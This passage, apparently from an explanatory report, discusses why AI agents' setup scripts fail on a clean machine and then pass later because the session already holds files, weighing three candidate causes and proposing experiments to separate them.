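They also tried to separate failures of the model from failures of the software around it, and attributed nine of 15 sampled incidents to the model and six to the software. The sample is too small to give reliable proportions, and it covered only the three most common contributing factors, which did not include losing track of a system's state.

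### How to tell the explanations apart

All three explanations could be true of the same script. A model might write the steps in an order it learned from people, fail to detect that a file won't exist yet, and then accept the result because the file was already there in the session. The evidence best supports the lasting session as the explanation for scripts that need the agent's own commands, but it doesn't favour any of the three for scripts that fail once and then pass because their steps are in the wrong order.

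An experiment could separate these causes by giving one model the same tasks under different conditions. In the first, the model would write each script without running anything. If scripts that fail at first and pass later were as common as in an ordinary session, the session could not be their main cause. In the second, the model would also receive a full list of what the clean machine contains. If that made the error much rarer, the model's poor knowledge of the machine would be a likely cause. Running every command in a fresh container would be less informative, because the agent would see the failure and could correct it whatever the cause.

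Researchers could give programmers the same tasks as the agents, then start each of both groups' scripts from the same clean state and run it twice. The experiment would need to be fairly large. If one script in 100 failed and then passed, a sample of 300 would contain three such scripts on average, but would still have a 5% chance of containing none.
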